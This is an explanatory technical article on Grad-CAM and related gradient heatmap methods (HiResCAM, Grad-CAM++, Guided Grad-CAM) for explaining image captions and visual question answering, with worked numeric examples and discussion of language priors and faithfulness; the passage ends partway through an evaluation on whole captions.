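# Gradient-based heatmaps for image captions and visual question answering

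## The problem: which part of the image produced this word?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) finds which parts of an image raise a chosen score inside a neural network. It produces a heatmap, a coarse grid laid over the image that is bright where the image's content raised the score. In image classification, the score is for a label such as "cat". Grad-CAM also works on models that describe images or answer questions about them, but language creates a difficulty in these cases.

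Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of yellow bananas at a market stall, asks "What color are the bananas?", and gets the answer "yellow". The model may have computed its answer from the part of the image that shows the bananas. But the question alone may have been enough, because the words "color" and "bananas" nearly always go with "yellow" in the data used to train such models. The answer is the same either way, so nobody can tell from it whether the model used the image. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses this question as its example of guessing, where the model answers "yellow" regardless of how ripe the bananas are. The paper adds that heatmaps from such models often highlight something irrelevant, such as the produce stand.

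### Captions and answers

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while an image captioning model writes a sentence that describes a picture. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) explain that captioning is harder because the sentence has to name the objects and also convey how they relate to each other, what they are like and what they are doing, in proper English. The model writes one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It then picks a word, which becomes part of the input for the next step. After "a man riding a", the words "horse" and "wave" are likely and "the" is very unlikely, even without the picture. So we can ask what the image contributed to each word of a caption separately, and the answer may differ a good deal between "horse"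 and "of".

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a free-form question and returns an answer in ordinary language. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task together with a large dataset. About 89% of the answers people gave for real photographs were a single word, so Agrawal and colleagues could treat the task as a choice among the 1,000 most frequent answers, each with its own logit. This resembles classification, except that the question changes which part of the image matters. "What color are the bananas?" and "Is the seller wearing a hat?" depend on different regions of the same photograph, so a heatmap for an answer makes sense only together with its question. Newer models write their answers piece by piece, as captioning models do, and for them the distinction between the two tasks has mostly disappeared.

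### Language priors and visual grounding

A language prior is a regularity in text that lets a model guess a word or an answer without the image. A word or answer is visually grounded when it depends on the image region it refers to. An answer can be correct without being grounded, which may be true of the answer about the bananas.

Priors can be very strong. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that, in the original dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have been correct 87% of the time, partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built reached about 58% accuracy with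 the image, while a version given only the question reached about 50%.

Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by asking workers to find, for each question, a similar picture with a different answer. Bananas were hard, because the workers had 24 candidate pictures to choose from and photographs of non-yellow bananas are rare. The workers gave up on 22% of all questions. Later researchers made the missing pictures themselves. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) asked a model what color an object is, without showing it the object, and then recolored the object in one of the five colors the model rated least likely. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses these recolored images, including a blue strawberry, and asks either what color the object is "here" or what color it is "usually". A model that answers "blue" to the "here" question can hardly have got the word from text.

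Recent models still rely on priors. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% on 960 questions without the image and 57–94% with it. Some of the score without the image must be luck, because the questions were multiple choice. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked each model a question without the image, then again with an image of a rare but real scene. When the image contradicted the model's first answer, GPT-5.5 kept that answer in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. The researchers chose the scenes to provoke such conflicts, so these rates do not apply to ordinary photographs. Overall, in all six open-weight families they tested, the largest model kept its first answer less often than the smallest, which points against their conclusion that larger models do no better.

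Withholding the image shows whether the picture as a whole mattered, but not which part. A model could depend on the picture while ignoring the bananas. A heatmap is supposed to show which part mattered, but software usually rescales it before display, so it can have a bright spot even when the image hardly affected the score.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose the heatmap for "yellow" is bright over the bananas. The model may still have relied on something else to produce the word. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of an explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, so a heatmap is faithful to the extent that it marks the regions the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, so a heatmap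 is plausible to the extent that it marks the regions a person would point to.

If the model guessed "yellow" from the question alone, a heatmap that highlights the bananas is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose instead that the model learned from its training photographs to associate market stalls with "yellow", and bases its answer on the wooden crates. A heatmap that highlights the crates would look wrong, but it would correctly show what the model used. Covering the crates would change this model's answer, while recoloring the bananas would not.

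In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. Its heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles, which few people would point to as reasons for the label "nurse". But 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the classifier was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. When the researchers balanced the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The pattern of errors and the effect of retraining make the heatmaps credible in a way that their appearance alone could not.

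Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human judgment can only measure plausibility, since people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that the implausible explanations are the useful ones. That seems too strong, because an implausible map may just be wrong, though a map that only confirms what people expect teaches them little. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

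### Three model designs

The source of a heatmap depends on how the model handles the image. The oldest relevant design joins a convolutional network to a recurrent one. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid with one number per image location, and these numbers are the layer's activations. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a feature map as a record of where some visual pattern is present. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, the grid measures 14 by 14. The captioning model of Vinyals and colleagues condenses the image into a single vector and passes it to a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from one word to the next. The recurrent network receives the image once, before the first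 word, and after that only words. In the question-answering model of Agrawal and colleagues, a recurrent network encodes the question, and the model multiplies the result with the image vector, element by element, before it scores the answers. Both models lose the picture's layout before they combine the image with language, so a heatmap has to be computed from the earlier feature maps.

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the uniform grid with boxes that a detector draws around objects and other prominent regions. The detector describes each box with 2,048 numbers. The model then computes an attention weight for every region, based on the question or on the caption so far, and passes the weighted average to its later layers. Selvaraju and colleagues (2019) warn against reading these weights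 as an explanation of the answer, because the later layers can disregard what they receive and follow the language prior. A region can therefore have a high weight without changing the answer.

Most current systems use a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens and lets each token draw on others. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a vector. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a learned projection then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the text, and the model predicts new text one piece at a time. Models built this way are called multimodal language models, and Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among them in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*. In ZAYA1-VL-8B,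 one visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. These models have no convolutional feature maps at the point where image and text meet, but the visual tokens keep a known order, so software can arrange them in a grid again. However, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that each layer mixes information across tokens, so a token deep in the network no longer represents only its own patch.

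### Gradients of any score

A gradient ties a heatmap to a particular word. If one activation in a feature map increases very slightly while the rest of the layer stays fixed, the gradient of the logit for "yellow" with respect to that activation is the change in the logit divided by the change in the activation. A large positive gradient means that slightly more of this pattern at this place would raise the score for "yellow". A gradient near zero means that a small change there would make almost no difference. Because the gradient measures sensitivity only to small changes, it does not directly measure what would happen if the bananas were removed from the picture.

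One backward pass through a neural network gives the gradient of a chosen score with respect to every earlier activation, without nudging the activations one at a time. The network is a long series of simple calculations, recorded in a computational graph. Each node in the graph is a number or an array of numbers, and the links show which nodes were used to calculate which others. Nearly all of these calculations are differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a proportionate change in the output. Software can therefore start from a node containing a single number, called the target score, and work backwards, multiplying the sensitivities along each path and adding up the paths. The target score can be a class score, the logit of an answer, the log-probability of the fourth word in a caption, or the log-probability of the whole caption. It cannot be the choice of a word,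 because the choice jumps from one word to another and has no useful gradient, so one uses the word's score and holds the earlier words fixed.

This family of heatmaps began with the class activation mapping of Zhou and colleagues, which uses no gradients. It works only on classifiers that average each feature map over the whole grid and pass the averages straight to the output layer. The output weights are then a direct measure of how much each feature map counts toward each class. Most networks of the time had further layers in between, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain the networks on 1.3 million images, which usually lowered accuracy slightly. The method could not be used on captioning and question-answering models, because they have a recurrent network or a fusion of image and question between the feature maps and the score.

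Selvaraju and colleagues removed that limit in 2016 by replacing the output weights with gradients, so the method no longer required changing or retraining the network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), a shorter paper from the same year, describes the method's scope most generally as "any differentiable node in a computational graph", including the words of a caption and the answer to a question. In 2019 Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues applied the idea to detected regions instead of feature maps. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most of which do not fully explain how they adapted it.

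## Computing a heatmap for any differentiable score

Grad-CAM computes a heatmap by running the model forward once and then partway backward. Selvaraju and colleagues described it for convolutional networks, where it takes six steps.

1. Run the model forward on the image, together with any question or earlier words, and store the feature maps A¹, A², A³ and so on from one convolutional layer.
2. Choose the target score y, for example the logit for "dog".
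3. Backpropagate from y to the stored feature maps. This gives one gradient, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, for each feature map k at each location (i, j).
4. Average the gradients of each feature map over its Z locations. The average is that map's weight, aₖ.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative sums with zero.
6. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between cells, and rescale it for display.

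In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are:

aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature map's weight estimates how strongly the score responds, averaged over all locations, to a slight increase in the visual pattern that the map records. Each feature map has one weight for all locations, so all variation between locations in the heatmap comes from the feature maps themselves.

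### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. A¹ responds to dog-like shapes and has the value 4 in its top-left cell. A² responds to cat-like shapes and has the value 2 in its bottom-right cell. All other cells are zero.

Suppose the averaged gradients of the "dog" logit are 0.5 for A¹ and −0.25 for A². The top left cell of the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the bottom right cell is −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The heatmap for "dog" is therefore bright only in the top left cell. If the averaged gradients of the "cat" logit are −0.25 for A¹ and 1 for A², the top left cell is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, and the bottom right cell is 2.

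| Target score | Weight of A¹ | Weight of A² | Top left before ReLU | Bottom right before ReLU | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit for "dog" | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 at top left |
| logit for "cat" | −0.25 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 at bottom right |
| "dog" minus "cat" | 0.75 | −1.25 | 3 | −2.5 | 3 at top left |

The image and its feature maps are the same in every row. Only the target changed, and with it the gradients.

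### Why the score need not be a class score

The target y enters the calculation only at step 3 and can be any differentiable score. The averaging and the weighted sum do not depend on what y means, so y can also be a combination of scores, such as the difference in the table's last row. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, describes Finer-CAM, which uses the difference between the logit of one class and that of a similar class. This helps to distinguish two species of bird, because features that both species share cancel out. The review also covers maps for the outputs of object detectors and for the similarity between an image and a text.

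Two Grad-CAM maps for "dog" may differ because one takes y to be the logit and the other takes it to be the probability. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found software that uses the probability, which is easier when a third party supplies the model and its logits are hard to reach. The probability of "dog" rises when the "dog" logit rises, but also when the logits of other classes fall, so its gradient includes the gradients of those logits with the opposite sign. If the only other class is "cat", the map for the probability p is the map for the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, and rescaling the map then hides how small its values were.

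Class activation mapping, the earlier method without gradients, follows as a special case. In the networks it applies to, the score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages (leaving out a constant):

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

If one activation in Aᵏ rises by a small amount, the average rises by 1/Z of that amount and the score changes by wₖ/Z times that amount. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every location, and its average is also wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM's weights thus equal the network's output weights divided by Z, which is the same for all feature maps and cancels out when software rescales the heatmap.

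The example's numbers fit such a network. With four locations, output weights of 2 and −1 for "dog" give gradients of 0.5 and −0.25. The two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The cells before ReLU, 2 and −0.5, also add up to 1.5. In such a network, the map before ReLU divides the score exactly among the locations.

In general, the score does not divide among the cells this way. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight "a partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer, because it treats all later calculations as a straight line with the slope they have at this particular image. In a captioning model, those calculations include a recurrent network. The formula still applies, but the heatmap's cells need not add up to the score, so the heatmap is an approximation whose quality someone has to check.

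### Choosing the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer. Its filters respond to large patterns such as parts of objects, and its activations keep the spatial layout that later fully connected layers discard. The maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of the networks VGG-16 and AlexNet. Filters in early layers cover small patches and respond to local features that matter mainly for the next layer. In a 200-layer network, the maps changed little between most neighboring layers and more where the grid size changed.

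The last layer is also the coarsest. In a 14-by-14 grid on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, and no choice of weights can locate anything more precisely than that. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) turn this limit into a rule that the target should occupy at least about four cells, two in each direction. A smaller object may lie between cell centers, in which case the brightest point of the enlarged map must fall outside it. Four cells cover about 2% of the image on a 14-by-14 grid but about 8% on a 7-by-7 grid, so a tennis ball would often be too small for the coarser grid.

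For small targets, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues add a second map from an earlier layer with a finer grid. They tested this on brain scans with small tumors and on photographs with larger objects. The second map began to help when targets were smaller than 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. It raised the share of maps whose brightest point lay on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest. It is therefore worth computing the target's size in cells before interpreting a blurry map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also lists careful choice of layer among the method's practical demands.

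### Keeping or reversing the negative values

ReLU removes the cells that lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because the map is meant to show what supports the target, and they expect negative cells to belong mostly to other objects. They tested ReLU on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by drawing a box around the largest bright area of each map and comparing it with a box that people had drawn. The error rate was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without it.

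Rescaling may cause part of the problem without ReLU. If software rescales the example's "dog" map so that its lowest value, −0.5, becomes 0 and its highest, 2, becomes 1, the two empty cells come out at 0.2 and look faintly warm.

The same experiment tested other variants. Replacing each gradient with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but the researchers thought the maps looked somewhat worse. They also noted that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map that confuses two. Using each feature map's largest gradient instead of the average gave an error of 59.96%. These figures measure agreement with boxes drawn by people, so they bear on plausibility but do not settle which variant is most faithful.

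Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them shows what counts against an output. For "dog", the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the heatmap has a single bright cell of 0.5 at bottom right, on the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, because removing the contents of the bright regions should make the model more confident in the target. This prediction is based on local gradients, so confirming it requires covering the cat and running the model again.

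Rescaling each map for "dog" to its own maximum hides the difference in their strength. The supporting evidence peaks at 2 and the opposing evidence at only 0.5, but after rescaling, both maps have an equally bright spot. Anyone comparing maps should keep the unscaled values or divide both maps by the same number. If no cell is positive, the map should be blank.

### Adding fine detail

A heatmap that covers a cat does not show which features led the model to answer "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM, also by Selvaraju and colleagues, adds detail from guided backpropagation, an older technique that carries gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but they look almost the same for "cat" and "dog". Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it by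 the sharp picture, pixel by pixel. The result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog beside it.

In one test, 43 online workers saw pictures made from photographs with two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each picture depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. However, there is reason to doubt the fine lines in these pictures. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, recount earlier findings that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that both it and Guided Grad-CAM still produce convincing pictures when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Plain Grad-CAM passed this randomization test. The stripes may therefore be visible because they are in the photograph,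 whether or not the model used them.

### When averaging fails

Averaging discards how the gradients differ between locations. Suppose A¹ again has a 4 at top left, but its gradients are +1 at top left, −1 at bottom right and zero elsewhere. More of this pattern at top left would raise the score, and more of it at bottom right would lower it. The average gradient is zero, so A¹ contributes nothing to the heatmap, even though the pattern is present only at top left, where the gradient is positive.

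The opposite error also occurs, where Grad-CAM highlights a location that does not affect the score. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 4 at top left and bottom right, and the gradient is 2 at top left and zero elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both corners the value 2.

Draelos and Carin propose to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location and then sums over the feature maps:

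HiResCAM map = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the first case above, HiResCAM gives 1 × 4 = 4 at the top left and zero elsewhere. In the second, it gives 8 at the top left and zero at the bottom right.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each location contributes to the score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map uses the last convolutional layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with a separate weight for each activation. The gradient with respect to an activation equals its weight, so multiplying the two gives the exact amount that the activation adds to the score. A positive cell in the map therefore marks a location that raised the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights over the grid, so its map does not match how the network computes the score.

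Draelos and Carin say that the proof does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers or to earlier convolutional layers. By the same reasoning, it does not cover captioning or question-answering models. A weaker property still holds in every network. If the score does not depend on a cell at all, the gradient there is zero and HiResCAM leaves the cell blank.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this property on a version of VGG-16. They permanently cut the connections from the lower part of its last feature maps and trained it on ImageNet. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect its output, but the right label was still among its top five predictions 87% of the time, compared with 90% without the cut. They then made 200 pictures with two animals of the same kind, one above the other, so that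 the lower animal lay mostly in those 54 rows. The part of the Grad-CAM map in those rows had about 22% of the whole map's Euclidean norm. For HiResCAM, the figure was zero. The network has three fully connected layers, so this result does not depend on the stricter guarantee.

HiResCAM made a different mistake in the same test, leaving the lower 61% of the image blank although only 24% of the image had no effect on the network's output. Each cell in the last convolutional layer draws on a wide area of the image, so pixels in the middle could still affect the output through cells higher up. Enlarging the grid assigns each cell's value only to the patch at the same position. Every map in this family has this limitation, so even one that describes the cells exactly is inexact for the pixels.

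Grad-CAM's errors can make its maps more attractive. Draelos and Carin showed online workers a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map for each of 250 combinations of image and class, all from one network for which HiResCAM is guaranteed to give the true contributions. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. Given the guarantee, this extra coverage came from Grad-CAM's averaging. The researchers also found that, in a chest scan, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

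Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps in many networks. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that when a layer's feature maps go directly into an average over the grid, as in the last block of ResNet, the gradient is the same at every location of a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. This is true whatever the model does with the averaged features afterwards, including passing them to a language model. The two methods can differ at an earlier layer, or in networks such as VGG-16 that keep the locations separate.

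Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also offer a compromise, SVD-Fusion CAM, which keeps only a few of the strongest patterns in the gradients. They treat Grad-CAM's averaging as approximating the full set of gradients with a spatially flat pattern, and they prove that no flat pattern can approximate the gradients better than the best single pattern computed from them. On the brain scans, the share of SVD-Fusion CAM's map inside the tumor was 2.19 times what a uniform map would give, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM at the same layer. But the strongest pattern holds only about a third of the gradients' energy (their summed squares), so the method reflects the gradients less exactly than HiResCAM does, even though it finds tumors better.

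### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) keeps one weight per feature map but computes it differently, and is meant to handle images that contain several objects of the same class. In the paper's example, three feature maps on a grid of 80 cells respond to different parts of the picture and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region nearly disappears even though each of its cells matters as much as any other active cell.

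Their remedy has two parts. It sets negative gradients to zero, and it multiplies each remaining gradient by its own factor α before adding them up:

aₖ = Σᵢⱼ αᵏᵢⱼ · ReLU(∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The factors come from second and third derivatives of the score, so Grad-CAM++ requires a smooth target. If the target is the exponential of the logit and only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature maps, the formula simplifies to α = 1/(2 + gS), where g is the gradient of the logit at that location and S is the sum of all activations in the feature map.

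Lerma and Lucas noticed that gS is usually small compared with 2. For one sample image, nearly all the factors lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and across 10,000 images they clustered around one half. Rescaling removes a constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. But when gS is close to −2, the factor becomes extremely large in magnitude, and the extremes in their data were about −1.4 million and 560,000. Lerma and Lucas also dispute the derivation, because it seeks a unique solution to an equation with far more unknowns than conditions.

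In the case where +1 and −1 cancelled, dropping the negative gradients gives an average of 0.25, and the top left corner reappears with the value 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues dimmed the parts of ImageNet pictures that each heatmap left dark, and the model's confidence fell by 37% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 47% with Grad-CAM. However, this measure favours larger bright areas because they leave more of the picture intact. With the blind network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM and placed about 29% of its map, by the same measure, in the strip that the network could not use. Grad-CAM++ may well be the better tool for finding all the dogs in a picture, but that is a weak reason to prefer it for explaining a model's answer.

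Eshghi and colleagues list saturation among the open limits of gradient methods, and none of these reweightings fixes it. Suppose a score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays level. At an activation of 4 the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ all leave the location blank, although removing the pattern would lower the score. Integrated Grad-CAM reduces this effect by adding up gradients along a path of altered inputs, but it requires more computation and a choice of path. Other methods, such as Score-CAM, avoid gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and records the score, but it may need a separate run for every feature map. In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, it was roughly eight times slower than the gradient methods.

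### What the method needs

Grad-CAM requires access to the inside of the model, not just its output probabilities. The user has to read the activations of a middle layer and run a backward pass, which uses the weights of every later layer.

A differentiable path must also connect the chosen layer to the target score. Choosing a word is not differentiable, whether the model takes the highest-scoring word or draws one at random, so the target has to be the word's score.

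Cropping also breaks the path of the gradient, though less obviously. Some systems first choose a region of the picture, cut it out and send the enlarged crop through the image encoder as a new image. The gradient of the final score then reaches the feature maps of the crop, but not those the system used to choose the region. The crop's coordinates don't provide a useful gradient either, because they are whole numbers of pixels. A heatmap for the crop can therefore show what mattered within it, but not why the system chose that region.

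Finally, the chosen layer must keep a spatial layout, so it must come before the network condenses the image into a single vector. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also had to exclude some layers inside their convolutional networks because those layers output a grid of only one cell, which becomes a uniform heatmap when enlarged. A transformer's visual tokens do keep a spatial layout, though their gradients need separate treatment.

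Outsiders cannot meet these requirements for many of the most widely used systems. If a company hosts a model and returns only text, they have no access to activations, gradients or a differentiable score. They can cover parts of the image and check whether the answer changes, but they cannot compute a Grad-CAM map. Researchers can compute one for open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL, but only the developers and people they give internal access can do so for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

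## Explaining a caption and its individual words

A captioning model scores every word it writes, so a Grad-CAM map can explain either the whole caption or a single word. A caption map shows which image regions made the whole sentence more likely, while a map for a word such as "horse" shows which regions made that word more likely at the point where the model wrote it. Both use the same feature maps and formula, but they can assign different importance to the same region.

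### The two targets

Each word's probability depends on the image and on the earlier words, called the fixed prefix because the calculation holds them constant. The probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(caption | image) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | fixed prefix, image)

This sum is the target score for the whole caption. Using the logarithm instead of the probability does not change how the map looks. Their gradients differ only by a factor equal to the probability, which is the same for every cell, so rescaling removes it. The logarithm is easier to compute with because the probability of a ten-word sentence can be extremely small.

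For a single word, the target is that word's logit or log-probability at its own step.

A user can give the model any sentence, including one it did not write, and read off the probability of each word. The resulting map shows which parts of the picture make that sentence more likely, and these may differ from the parts that led the model to its own caption. Several of the experiments below use sentences that people or other models wrote.

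### Influence through earlier words

A word map misses any influence the image had through the prefix. Suppose a model writes "a man talking on a cell phone". Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) point out in *Knowing When to Look* that a model can often predict "phone" after "talking on a cell" from language alone, as it can "sign" after "behind a red stop". With the prefix fixed, the picture hardly affects the score for "phone", so the map for that word is nearly blank before rescaling. Yet the phone in the picture did influence the caption, mainly through "talking" and "cell". Without a phone in the photograph, the model would probably have written a different phrase that didn't include the word.

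The gradient includes any effect of the image that the recurrent network carries forward in its memory, and leaves out only the image's effect on which words the model generated. The caption map includes the terms for "talking" and "cell", so it can highlight the phone even when the map for "phone" does not.

Some evidence suggests that the relevant region can matter before the model names the object. Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara (2022), in *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, used gradient methods other than Grad-CAM to find the most influential region at each step of a caption. They compared the detector's label for that region with each noun in the caption. In one example, the skis were the most influential region one step before the word "skis". For one of their models, the average match between nouns and regions rose from 75.0 to 80.6 out of 100 when they also counted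 the region from the previous step. Some of this rise is automatic, because the score takes the best match among the steps it considers, so adding a step cannot lower it. Still, the result is a good reason to look at the maps for neighboring words before concluding that a model named an object without using its region.

### Uncertain words count for more

The words of a caption do not contribute equally to its map. To see why, start with how a model turns the logits y into the probability of a word c:

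p_c = exp(y_c) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

log p_c = y_c − log Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

If an activation in a feature map changes slightly, every logit changes a little, and the log-probability changes by

d log p_c = dy_c − Σⱼ pⱼ dyⱼ

The last term is the average change over all words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. A region therefore raises the log-probability of "horse" only if it raises the logit for "horse" by more than this average. If there are only two candidate words, c and r, then p_r = 1 − p_c and the formula simplifies to

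d log p_c = (1 − p_c)(dy_c − dy_r)

With a larger vocabulary the factor (1 − p_c) stays the same, and dy_r becomes the weighted average over all the other words.

For a word with a probability of 0.5 the factor is 0.5, and for a word with a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01. If the image affects the logits equally in both cases, the first word counts 50 times as much in the caption map. Caption maps therefore give more weight to words with lower probabilities. If "cell" had a probability of 0.5 and "phone" 0.99, nearly everything the map shows about the phone would come from "cell".

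This often helps, because it keeps predictable words such as "of" from cluttering the map. But a word can also have a high probability because the object is in plain view. If a large dog fills the photograph and "dog" has a probability of 0.99, the caption map may be brighter over the parts of the image that decided between "sitting" and "lying". When a person wrote the caption, the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities have a factor close to one and may dominate the map.

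For a single word, rescaling removes the factor. The log-probability map still differs from the logit map, because evidence that raises the logits of all candidate words equally cancels out in the log-probability.

### Why word maps do not add up to the caption map

If each word's target is its log-probability, the gradients for the words sum to the gradient for the whole caption. The weights that Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps therefore sum in the same way, and so do the weighted sums of the maps in each cell. Grad-CAM then applies a ReLU, after which the word heatmaps generally no longer sum to the caption's heatmap.

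Suppose a photograph shows a man in the left cell and a horse in the right cell, and only the words "man" and "horse" matter. The left cell supports the word "man", but the man's posture makes "bicycle" more likely than "horse", so that cell is strongly negative for "horse".

| Target | Left cell before ReLU | Right cell before ReLU | Heatmap (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-probability of "man" | 3 | −1 | 3, 0 |
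| log-probability of "horse" | −4 | 2 | 0, 2 |
| the two word maps added | – | – | 3, 2 |
| log-probability of the caption | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 |

The man is the brightest part of the sum of the word maps, but he is missing from the caption map. Both maps are correct for their targets, because his presence made "man" more likely and the caption as a whole less likely. A dark area in a caption map can therefore be a region that made one word more likely and another less likely. Only the values before ReLU show both effects.

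### Tests on whole captions

Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for captions from neuraltalk2, a public captioning model that joins a VGG-16 network to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. The model has no attention mechanism, and its training data had no boxes or outlines linking words to image regions. They took the gradient of the caption's log-probability with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

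In one example, the map marks every kite and person in the picture, even though they are fairly small. In another, it marks a pizza and a man but leaves out a woman nearby, whom the caption does not mention. This suggests that the map depends on the caption and does not mark every prominent object. The model may still have used the woman. Her region may have raised the logit for "woman", a rival to "man", which would make the map's values there negative, and ReLU would then set them to zero and leave the region dark.

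The researchers also measured how well the maps match a described region. They used DenseCap, a model that finds regions in a picture and captions each one, to produce five region captions per image. They then gave each caption to neuraltalk2 as the target and divided the map's average value inside the described box by its average value outside.

| Map | Average inside the box ÷ average outside |
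|---|---|
| Uniform map | 1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.32 ± 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.27 ± 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6.38 ± 0.99 |

A map with a ratio of 3.27 can still have most of its total value outside the box. For example, a box that covers a fifth of the picture would contain about 45% of it.

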